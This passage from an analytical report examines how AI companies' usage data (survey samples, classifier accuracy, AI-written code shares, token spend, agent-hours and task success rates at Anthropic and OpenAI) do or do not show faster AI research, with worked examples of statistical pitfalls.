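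The samples also don't show how traffic on Claude.ai compares with traffic on the API. For November 2025, Anthropic chose to sample equal numbers from each, one million conversations from Claude.ai and one million records from the API. Real traffic on one could be many times that on the other.

Growth multiples have a similar weakness, because they leave out the starting number of users. OpenAI found that weekly users of Codex among its business customers had grown 108-fold in legal work since February 2026, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering. Engineering could still have added more users than legal work. If 50 lawyers and 20,000 engineers had been using Codex in February, for example, those multiples would mean about 5,000 more lawyers and 80,000 more engineers.

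In the same publication, OpenAI ranks its business customers each month by output tokens per active user and calls the top 10% "frontier firms", a label unrelated to building frontier models. In January these firms produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking. By June the ratio was 8.3. A gap is expected because OpenAI selects the top group by the same quantity it then compares. The widening is still informative, although the group can contain different companies each month. A company that sets up one very long-running agent could enter the group without its staff delegating much more than before.

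OpenAI has published message volumes for scientific use. In 2025, average weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced topics in science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million, or by about 47%. This shows that the activity grew, which a share could not show, but not that science became a larger part of ChatGPT use. ChatGPT gained a great many users that year, and if total traffic grew by more than 47%, science's share shrank. With roughly 1.3 million weekly users sending these messages, the average was only six or seven per person per week, fewer than one would expect from a researcher who delegates whole projects.

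### Who answered the survey

Usage logs contain tasks, and analysts usually have to guess who is behind them. Anthropic's Economic Index Survey of April 2026 is an exception because it asked people about their jobs. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, took up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June, and dropped everyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 respondents.

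| Occupational group | Survey respondents | Claude sessions | US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | about 30% | about 30% | 4% |
| Management | 23% | 4% | 7% |

The sample does not represent the workforce well. People in computing are overrepresented about sevenfold, and jobs in transport, construction and food service are underrepresented. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that people chose whether to respond. The five-session cut-off skews the sample further by removing occasional users, who are presumably more typical of the workforce. The comparison is also approximate, because Claude's users live all over the world and the benchmark is the US workforce.

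The survey is much more informative about software developers. They make up thirty per cent of the 9,700 respondents, or about 2,900 people, which is enough to keep the random error in a percentage within two points. Estimates could still be off by more, because all of them use Claude and were willing to fill in a questionnaire, but one can at least compare programmers with other occupations. The survey offers almost no evidence about frontier researchers. A few may have answered, but they would be in the same occupational category as web developers and people who run help desks.

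The task in a session can differ from the user's job. Managers were nearly a quarter of respondents, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for things other than managing. Someone who runs an engineering team may use a session to write a script, so the log contains a programming task. The reverse must happen too, with programmers drafting performance reviews. A rise in computing tasks therefore may not mean a rise in use by programmers, even if the classifier makes no errors.

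Women made up only 12% of the linked sample, and the women who answered used Claude differently from the men. After accounting for occupation, Anthropic found that the share of their sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, and the share in Claude Code was 6.3 points lower. If women had been half of the sample and the difference had held, the average automation share would have been lower by (0.50 − 0.12) × 7.3, or about 2.8 points. For comparison, automation on Claude.ai fell by four points in late 2025. A change in who uses Claude (the composition effect) could therefore produce a good part of a fall like that even if nobody changed their habits.

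The user base is changing. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and says that the newest users bring lower-wage tasks. A trend across all users therefore combines changes in existing users' behaviour with the arrival of different users. An analyst could separate the two by following the same accounts over time, but the headline series doesn't do this.

### Why the coding share varies so much

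Vendors' estimates of how much people use AI for programming differ widely. For August 2025, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up 36% of use on Claude.ai and about 44% of API traffic. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT put programming at 4.2% of messages. Some of the gap exists because Claude's users were unusually technical from the start, but much of it comes from what each company counted.

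OpenAI's study covered personal plans, on which more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The Economic Index is built around occupational tasks and tries to filter out other uses, with mixed success. Even if every programming message on ChatGPT had been for work, programming would have made up only about 14% of work messages. On that assumption, Claude's share would still be well above ChatGPT's, but by less than three to one instead of about nine to one. OpenAI also counted messages, while Anthropic counted conversations, and one long debugging conversation can contain dozens of messages.

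Definitions matter just as much within a single company. Anthropic's June 2026 report classified the main output of each chat and Cowork conversation, and about a sixth were code or other technical work. Half a year earlier, computing tasks had made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations. Some programmers had moved to Claude Code, but the earlier figure also classified conversations by task rather than by output. Finding out why a query is slow, for example, is a computing task, but its main output is an explanation.

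The product that usage data comes from probably matters more than the company that developed it. In a sample of more than ten million messages from business customers, OpenAI found that writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and operating computer systems together made up nearly 75% of messages in its agents. Both products run on the same models. The difference extends well beyond engineering departments. In design, for example, coding accounted for almost 60% of agentic messages. Data from either product alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how OpenAI's business customers use its models.

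Industry rankings also depend on which product is measured. In OpenAI's data, manufacturing companies used ChatGPT more intensively than any other industry but came last for both Codex and the API. Professional and scientific services led in Codex adoption and API intensity. AI research laboratories presumably resemble the second group more closely, so a study of their work based only on chat data would rely on the least informative of the three products.

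Data from other vendors fit this account. Microsoft's 2025 study of 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, a chat assistant attached to a search engine, found that people mostly wanted help with gathering information and writing. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models from many vendors, reported that programming grew from about 11% of its tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. OpenRouter's figures don't depend on one company's customers, but they have their own bias, because the people who use such a service are mostly building software and because counting tokens gives agents far more weight than chats.

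None of these sources includes people who use no AI, so national surveys are a natural outside check. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they use AI, and the polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use it at work. Both surveys cover all vendors, so they can show whether rapid growth in one company's logs is part of a wider change or a shift between competitors. They provide little detail about how AI is used, since a firm that tidies its emails with a chatbot and a firm that runs agents overnight can both answer yes. They also can't track frontier research, because so few people do it. If 10,000 of the roughly 160 million people employed in the US did such work, a poll of 20,000 employees would include about one of them.

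Interviews can capture some of what both logs and polls miss. Anthropic talked to people at 58 companies about how AI was changing their work, and heard about reduced hiring but few layoffs. All 58 companies use Claude, so the interviews have the same selection problem as Claude's usage logs. Anyone can study public collections of chats, but as Anthropic points out, they lean towards casual use.

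### Finding the researchers

An analyst studying research has to decide which sessions belong to researchers. Anthropic's November 2026 study, the largest attempt so far, covers 207,049 sessions between 2 August and 30 September: 128,914 in chat or Cowork and 78,135 in Claude Code. All of them came from consumer plans (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 2026).

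Anthropic identified research from the content of each session and did not check who the user was. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), from the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, describes the method in detail. One classifier detects whether a transcript contains scientific research. Another assigns it to a field, a subfield and a task in SciNet, a catalogue of science roughly like O*NET's catalogue of jobs. SciNet has 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. Lukas Althoff, one of the study's lead authors, created it with Cristian Alamos. They used a language model to build the entries and thousands of papers to check them.

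SciNet also includes estimates of how researchers spend their time, which gives the study something most usage data lack: a benchmark.

| Activity | Share of research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

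According to PyTorchKR, the time column leaves out teaching, peer review and other duties, which take up 63.4% of researchers' estimated working time. Data analysis is therefore about a tenth of the whole working week. The number of sessions also doesn't measure time, because a researcher may spend two days on an analysis and open Claude once, or open it twenty times to polish a single abstract. The table shows where people use Claude more or less often than their schedules would suggest, but it can't show how much of any activity Claude has taken over.

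Very few sessions are classified as forming ideas and hypotheses, which could mislead anyone looking for the automation of research as a whole. Surveyed scientists ranked this activity as the most important for research results, according to EconoTimes. One reason for the low share may be that people develop ideas during sessions that Anthropic's classifier labels as something else, since it assigns each session only one task. The share also depends on the product, and was 8% in a separate sample from Claude Science, which entered beta testing in June 2026. The 528 scientists in the survey were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, so their ranking may not hold in AI research.

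### Can one pick out AI researchers?

Judged by subject, the data does cover AI research. SciNet has a subfield for artificial intelligence and machine learning, which is one of the most heavily represented in the study. It contains 1.2% of the world's researchers but, as PyTorchKR reports, accounts for 5.0% of the research sessions in Claude chat and Cowork and 15.2% of those in Claude Code. People working on AI topics therefore appear about four times as often as their numbers would predict in chat and Cowork, and almost 13 times as often in Claude Code. Together the two shares amount to some 18,000 sessions. The subfield identifies AI work better than the O*NET tasks, which often don't separate AI development from other programming.

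Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known labels. The classifier got the field right 83% of the time, the subfield 74% and the task 69%. About half of the transcripts contained the label's wording, which made them easier to classify. Without those, task accuracy fell to 64%. Real sessions are probably messier than the synthetic transcripts.

A classifier with 74% accuracy can overstate the share of a small category. If 40 of 1,000 research sessions were about AI, it would recognise about 30 of them and mislabel about 250 of the other 960. If 20 of those 250 were labelled as AI, the published share would be 5% instead of the true 4%, and two in five of the sessions counted as AI would be about something else. Such errors are plausible, since biologists and economists also train neural networks. But errors alone could hardly explain the overrepresentation of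 AI work in Claude Code, because well over half of all misassigned sessions would have to fall into this one subfield out of 318. The overrepresentation is almost certainly real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The subject of a session doesn't show who the user works for. The 18,000 sessions could come from doctoral students, hobbyists training small models at home, or engineers at startups, and the published data doesn't distinguish between them. Staff at a frontier AI company would normally use a business account or internal tools, both of which the study excludes. The initial filter may also remove some relevant work. Much of AI development consists of cleaning training data, keeping clusters of processors running and making code faster. A classifier designed to identify scientific research could reasonably label this as ordinary software engineering, even though it might speed up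 development of the next model.

Other studies identify researchers differently, which changes the results. For *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*, OpenAI counted a message as advanced if it was oriented towards research and needed graduate-level expertise to answer. This would include messages from a strong student working through a textbook with a research question in mind. OpenAI compares the 1.3 million weekly users who send such messages with a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of people, or roughly eight million, are scientists. OpenAI didn't establish that these users are scientists, so the two figures don't show that a sixth of scientists use ChatGPT for advanced work.

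Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from people enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. They found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, whereas Anthropic's study found heavy use for data analysis. Part of the difference may come from how the studies combined their data. Suppose one scientist sends 900 messages about code and nine others send ten each about their manuscripts. Code is then 91% of all messages but only 10% of what the average scientist does. Anthropic's study pooled sessions, which gives most weight to the heaviest users, while an average across scientists weights each person equally. The pooled figure is better for measuring the amount of AI work, and the average across scientists is better for describing typical habits.

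Estimates of adoption depend just as much on the choice of sample. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* estimates that about 2.1% of scientists whose profiles on the code-hosting site GitHub link to ORCID, a registry of researchers, used Claude Code in February 2026. The share was around 1.4% among mathematicians and environmental scientists and 3.4% among economists and social scientists. The method presumably depends on public code, so it would miss anyone who keeps their work private. Surveys can instead overestimate adoption. In late February and March 2026, Anthropic asked quantitative social scientists about their use of coding agents, after recruiting them for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts. The offer may have attracted people already curious about such tools, although the respondents were fairly similar to an earlier group who had received a more generic invitation.

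The public data support a fairly narrow claim about AI research, that people working on AI topics use Claude, and above all its coding agent, far more than would be expected from their numbers. Finding out whether the same holds inside the companies that build frontier models, and by how much, requires those companies' figures on their own staff, such as the count of agent hours by Wilmers and colleagues.

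## Usage figures from inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI fill the largest gap in the public samples by publishing figures on how their own staff use AI. Few of these figures are direct measures of research. Most are totals of something easier to log, such as lines of code, tokens or hours of running time, divided by a number of people or the hours they worked. The result depends on what the company includes in the numerator and denominator.

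### Code written by AI

Engineers "merge" code when they add it to a company's shared codebase, normally after a review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025. The share is the number of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, divided by the total number of merged lines.

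Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, an estimate that includes the scripts and experimental code left out of the 80% figure. The omission matters here because researchers write a lot of code for a single experiment and then throw it away. The 80% figure may also be too low even for the code it covers. Anthropic's attribution system misses some lines, and the remaining 20% includes code generated by ordinary software, so people typed less than a fifth of the total.

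Claude's share of code can rise just because Claude writes longer code. Suppose people write 1,000 lines a week and Claude writes 4,000, or 80% of the total. If Claude then writes 9,000 lines to build the same features, because it adds more comments and tests, its share rises to 90%, even though the product and the amount of human work are the same.

Anthropic's other well-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure is calculated by dividing merged lines by engineers' working days, so it leaves out work other than merging code, such as reviewing a colleague's design or spending two days on a bug that takes one line to fix. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

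The baseline is also slightly uncertain. Anthropic's introduction compares today's output with 2021 to 2025, while the detailed discussion compares it with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose, so the 2021 to 2025 average would be higher than the 2024 level and the multiple would be less than eight. The introduction is probably just loosely worded.

The two figures can be checked against each other. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. Claude's 80% would be 640 lines, leaving 160 from other sources. That is 60% more than the engineer's total output in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's engineers now type more than they used to, and one of them reported writing no code for about five months. Either Claude's true share is closer to 90%, which would leave 80 lines, or much of the remainder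 is automatically generated code.

Some of the extra code is useful but isn't research. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. These fixes count towards the eightfold rise, but they were improvements to the reliability of an existing service rather than research. In an earlier internal survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they would otherwise have skipped, including building dashboards and other nice-to-have tools.

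Researchers' own estimates of their gains are lower than the eightfold increase in code, which does not itself show how much research has sped up. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

The October 2026 employment report by Wilmers and colleagues counted commits, which are saved sets of changes, instead of lines of code. Commits per engineer had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary on the PyTorchKR forum. Programmers decide how much to put into a commit. If an agent saves its work after every small step, the count rises even though the finished change is the same.

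The report also has better evidence than the raw count. It compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters produced much more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as human-written code. This is evidence against the extra code being mostly junk, although engineers can also leave unneeded code in place. The researchers acknowledge that the adopters chose when to start. An engineer who started using an agent at the beginning of a large new project would have written more code that month anyway.

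Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share above 30%. Both statements predate the widespread use of coding agents, so they are too old to show whether Google is behind Anthropic. The AI-generated share of new code can also rise when engineers accept more autocomplete suggestions, even if they would have typed nearly the same lines themselves.

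### Tokens and dollars

*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, June 2026) summarised a paper on the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens generated within OpenAI each week. For the average employee, its share was just over 85%. The company-wide figure is higher because it gives the most weight to the heaviest users, who work almost entirely in Codex.

Both percentages describe how employees divide their use between OpenAI's own tools, and neither includes work done without AI. If an employee starts asking Codex questions they used to ask ChatGPT, Codex's share rises. The increase is larger than the number of questions alone would produce, because agents write more tokens than chatbots do.

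OpenAI also found that the median active user in its research department generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The multiple was 27 in engineering and 13 in the legal department. These figures exclude inactive users and don't show the starting levels. Token counts also depend on the model. If a new model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer where the old one wrote 2,000, usage rises fivefold for the same question.

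The paper's figures on task length come from outside customers. A model read transcripts from a random 0.1% of individual users and estimated how long a person would have needed for each request. In May 2026, 70.2% of these users made at least one request that would have taken a person more than an hour, and 25.6% made at least one that would have taken more than eight hours. OpenAI describes these estimates as directional rather than exact. It later estimated the length of its own researchers' tasks as well.

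The phrase "at least one" makes the measure sensitive to how often people use Codex. Suppose one request in a hundred is an eight-hour task. A user who makes ten requests has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of making at least one such request, and a user who makes thirty has a 26% chance. The published share could therefore more than double with no change in the kind of work people delegate.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), converts tokens into dollars at the prices the company's API customers pay. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The data covers most, but not all, of their agent use.

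The growth has been very fast. Tunguz, an investor, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing OpenAI's November report, gives $2,400 for October. That is roughly a fourfold rise every two months, which fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

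These dollar figures are based on OpenAI's list prices, which OpenAI itself doesn't pay. They can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. A job that uses a million tokens counts as $10 at one price and $30 at another, even if it produces the same script. This kind of change may have happened between mid-August and October, when the dollar value quadrupled while agents' running time per researcher rose by roughly 84%. The comparison is crude because one figure is a median and the other an average, but the dollar value of an hour of agent time seems to have about doubled. Newer models may cost more per token, or agents may be using more tokens per hour. Only the second would suggest that agents get more work done per hour.

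Usage also varies widely around the median. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI reach $23,000 a day. A few people running many agents could account for much of the total while the median user works quite differently.

OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question to gauge how much its staff value agents. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that people at OpenAI find agents very useful, but respondents were guessing about a trade they didn't have to make, and most probably didn't know precisely how their team would manage with 40% fewer people.

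### What the tokens are for

Unlike most usage data, OpenAI's September report sorts tokens by the kind of research work they were used for. It uses a six-phase taxonomy from Epoch AI, modelled on the O*NET catalogue of occupations but designed for frontier AI development.

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications |
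| Build | code and datasets |
| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models |
| Analyse | experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Every token in OpenAI's data comes from the research organisation, so AI development isn't mixed with other programming the way it is in the Economic Index. The taxonomy also separates building a training system from running it.

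OpenAI found that use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing, but technical help and monitoring runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of output tokens.

Planning's small share of tokens is poor evidence that people still do nearly all the planning, though that may be true, and OpenAI says that people set its research priorities. An agent might use 200 tokens to recommend one of two experiments and 50,000 to write the code for it. Planning would then be 0.4% of the tokens even if the agent made every decision. By contrast, token counts can overstate monitoring, because an agent that checks a healthy training run every five minutes writes a new status report each time, even when nothing has changed.

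OpenAI also counted the posts per day in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, a measure that doesn't depend on tokens, and found a decline. As far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Several teams have also noticed falling attendance at their troubleshooting office hours, and one has stopped holding them. This is fairly convincing evidence that agents replaced some human help, although posts can also decline because the infrastructure breaks less often.

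A related series tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Because this average excludes people who ran no experiments, it can rise when those who used to run one or two stop, even if nobody runs more. It can also rise if researchers split one large experiment into ten small ones. OpenAI notes that the increase coincided with greater use of Codex but also with significant growth in the company's computing power, which would allow more experiments with or without agents.

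### Agent hours

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts this at 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The count includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Agent-workdays totalled less than human workdays before June, and by October they averaged 5.7 per researcher.

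Running several agents at once makes such totals easy to reach. Five agents running for five hours each total 25 hours, or 3.1 workdays. In October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents, according to The Rundown AI.

Running time has no fixed relation to output, so Tunguz is wrong to treat the ratio as a claim that researchers are three times as productive. For the same tasks, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6 if OpenAI doubled the speed of its models, and rise to 6.2 if server congestion made every reply take twice as long.

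Anthropic's equivalent figure is that in August, interactive agents, which employees direct, ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. This ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out, so the total for all agents is higher.

Sources differ on when agents overtook people at Anthropic. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, gives March 2026 for autonomous and interactive agents combined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays Guardian coverage, gives May. Both dates could be right if the May date refers to interactive agents alone, since leaving out autonomous agents would make the date later.

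### Comparing 3.1 with 6 to 1

Anthropic and OpenAI counted different people and different agents, so their figures for agent labour in the same month are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is about twice OpenAI's. The difference is not due to the units, because 3.1 workdays per workday is the same as 3.1 hours per hour.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in August 2026 | 3.1 | 6 |
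| Staff | research organisation | whole company |
| Ratio for the research organisation | 3.1 | 19 |
| Agents | most coding-agent use, with subagents | interactive agents only |

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* gives a figure of 19 for Anthropic's research organisation, which is the natural one to compare with OpenAI's 3.1. This comparison widens the gap from a factor of two to a factor of six. Anthropic's figure also excludes fully autonomous agents, so if anything it should be too low.

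Waiting time could explain most of the gap. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* also reports that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions passes while the agent waits for a person. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, interprets the finding the same way. If Anthropic's 19 hours include all the time a session was open, agents were working for only about 3.8 of them, close to OpenAI's 3.1, and the company-wide ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2. If the 19 hours already exclude waiting, the gap remains and Anthropic's researchers had a very large number of sessions open.

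Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, instead describes the 80% as the share of delays that come from waiting for people. If that is right, agents spent less of their time idle and the correction would be smaller.

Companies can also count human hours differently. OpenAI uses a standard eight-hour day. If another company used the hours people actually work, and they worked ten, its ratio would be a fifth lower for the same agents. These differences make the figures unsuitable for ranking the two companies. OpenAI's rise from 3.1 to 5.7 is more informative because the company and the unit stayed the same, though its meaning depends on whether agents became slower or researchers left more of them running.

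### How a classifier judges success

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. This is a closer measure of useful output than running time, but someone has to decide what counts as success. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", presumably a model that can use tools to search for evidence as well as read a transcript.

Suppose a researcher asks Codex to write a filter that removes duplicate documents from a training dataset. The classifier estimates how long a person would have needed. An estimate of three hours puts the task in the two-to-four-hour group. The classifier then checks for evidence of how the task turned out. Training a model with the filtered data suggests success, while giving up and writing the filter by hand suggests failure. If the session ends just after Codex reports that the filter is ready, there may be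 no way to tell. The classifier also checks whether the researcher had to intervene.

OpenAI's published success rates for January to July exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, along with data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The second rule removes noisy points. The first can change the result a great deal. Imagine 1,000 tasks, of which 300 clearly succeed, 350 clearly fail and 350 are uncertain. The published rate is 300 out of 650, or 46%. If all the uncertain tasks failed, the true rate is 30%, and if they all succeeded, it is 65%. In general, with a published rate r and an uncertain share u, the true rate lies between

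r(1 − u) and r(1 − u) + u.

Which end of the range is more likely depends on why the outcomes are uncertain. Researchers may abandon failed attempts without comment, and excluding those sessions makes agents look better than they are. Researchers may also leave without comment once they have a finished script, and excluding those sessions has the opposite effect.

Dropping these tasks can also create a false trend in the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 400 of every 1,000 tasks in both March and October, and every failure is obvious because something crashes. In March, the classifier can confirm only half of the successes and the other 200 are dropped, so the published rate is 200 out of 800, or 25%. By October, better records let it confirm all 400, so the published rate rises to 40% even though the agents haven't improved.

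Interventions matter just as much. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help. Counting every assisted task as a success would credit the agent with some of the researcher's work, but excluding them all would understate the agent's usefulness, since a researcher who answers one question may still save most of a day.

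### The rise from 23% to 46%

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), focuses on how often agents succeed without intervention. According to The Rundown AI, agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates exclude tasks that researchers kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected an agent to fail.

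Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference code, which runs a trained model to produce answers. Udinmwen describes the second result as a 75% failure rate. But if any task that needed intervention counted as a failure, some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher corrected one mistake.

This variation means that a change in what researchers delegate can move the average on its own. Take a simplified case with only these two types of work and constant success rates. If m is the share of monitoring tasks, then

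average success = 0.79m + 0.25(1 − m) = 0.25 + 0.54m.

The average rises from about 30% to about 47% if monitoring goes from 10% to 40% of tasks. For that to happen, researchers would only have to hand over more of the work that agents already did well. This is plausible, since OpenAI's September report found notable growth in the monitoring of runs, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

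The mix could also have shifted toward harder problems, since researchers may trust agents with them as the agents improve. The average would then understate the improvement. Time estimates don't fully control for this, because three hours of tidying a dataset and three hours of finding a subtle bug in a training algorithm fall into the same group.

An analyst could hold the mix of tasks constant by weighting October's success rate for each type of task by that type's share in March. If the average were still near 46%, changes in the mix of task types couldn't explain the rise. A stronger test would give the March and October agents the same set of old tasks. That would remove the effect of researchers learning what to delegate, but it would also turn the measure into a benchmark, which would lose some of the realism that makes usage data useful.

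Sorting tasks by estimated length creates another possible error. If the classifier starts giving slightly longer estimates, the hardest tasks in the one-to-two-hour group move up to the two-to-four-hour group, where they are among the easiest. The success rate then rises in both groups even though no task's outcome has changed. Nothing indicates that this happened at OpenAI, but the results in the two longer groups would look much the same if it had.

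Such effects probably don't account for the whole rise. Success doubled in one group and nearly tripled in the other over seven months, while OpenAI released much stronger models. How much the agents improved is still unknown, because better delegation would also have raised these figures.

In OpenAI's interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents contributed to at least some of the ideas in a frontier model, and this might take up only a few lines of a log.

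### Success and leadership at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses a model to judge whether Claude Code sessions succeed. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups them by length. Anthropic's rate also rises if users start fixing small faults later in an editor instead of correcting them during the session.

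In another analysis, Anthropic tested whether Claude would have made better decisions than the company's researchers. It found 129 moments, in sessions from January to March 2026, when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. Anthropic gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It judged the proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

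These win rates cover only moments when the researcher did badly. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the other nine were strong moves, Mythos Preview would win about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models got better at spotting detours, but it doesn't show that Claude usually has better judgment than an Anthropic researcher.

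Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader figure, the share of AI research and development that AI leads. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

The measure weights tasks by human working time, so a decision that would occupy a researcher for a week counts for more than a long file that takes an hour to write. This avoids the main weakness of token counts. But Claude supplies some of the ratings, and the line between leading a task and helping with it is vague, so a new version of Claude could raise this share just as a new classifier raised the automation share. Outsiders also have limited ability to check such evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration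 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

The 26% is also far below the share of merged code that Claude writes, which had passed 80% three months earlier. The two figures cover different work, since much research involves no merged code, but the gap suggests that Claude writes a great deal of code for tasks that people still lead.

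## What more activity says about faster research

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, but that doesn't make the company's research eight times as fast, and Anthropic doesn't claim it does. Getting from code to better models involves four quantities, and the first can rise a lot while the last rises only a little.

| Quantity | What it is | What one must know to reach the next |
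|---|---|---|
| Activity | lines of code, tokens, agent hours | how useful the extra activity is, and how large a part of research it makes up |
| Researcher uplift | the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output | how far research depends on labour rather than computing power |
| Overall research speed | how fast a company finds better ways to build models | how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and how much models gain from larger training runs alone |
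| Capability progress | how fast the models get better | |

For example, a researcher might write eight times as much code and get 2.5 times as much done. The laboratory's research might then run 1.7 times as fast, because experiments still wait for processors. Its models might improve only 1.4 times as fast, because part of their improvement has always come from larger training runs.

### From code to researcher uplift

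Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked out in July 2026 what the eightfold figure would imply for researcher uplift. Kwa defines an uplift of 2 as AI being as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything, from thinking to typing. Hiring twice as many researchers would usually achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

The calculation uses a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The simplest common one, called Cobb-Douglas, is

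Y = c^β × n^(1−β),

where Y is research output, c is the amount of code, n is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and n stays the same, the uplift U is the new output divided by the old:

U = (Mc)^β n^(1−β) / (c^β n^(1−β)) = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

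Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The choice greatly affects the uplift, which would be 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. The true value could be lower, if a new experiment script is worth little until someone has time to interpret the results, or higher, if researchers can replace careful thought with many quick trials. Kwa therefore also used a constant-elasticity production function, which allows any elasticity σ:

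Y = [β c^ρ + (1−β) n^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

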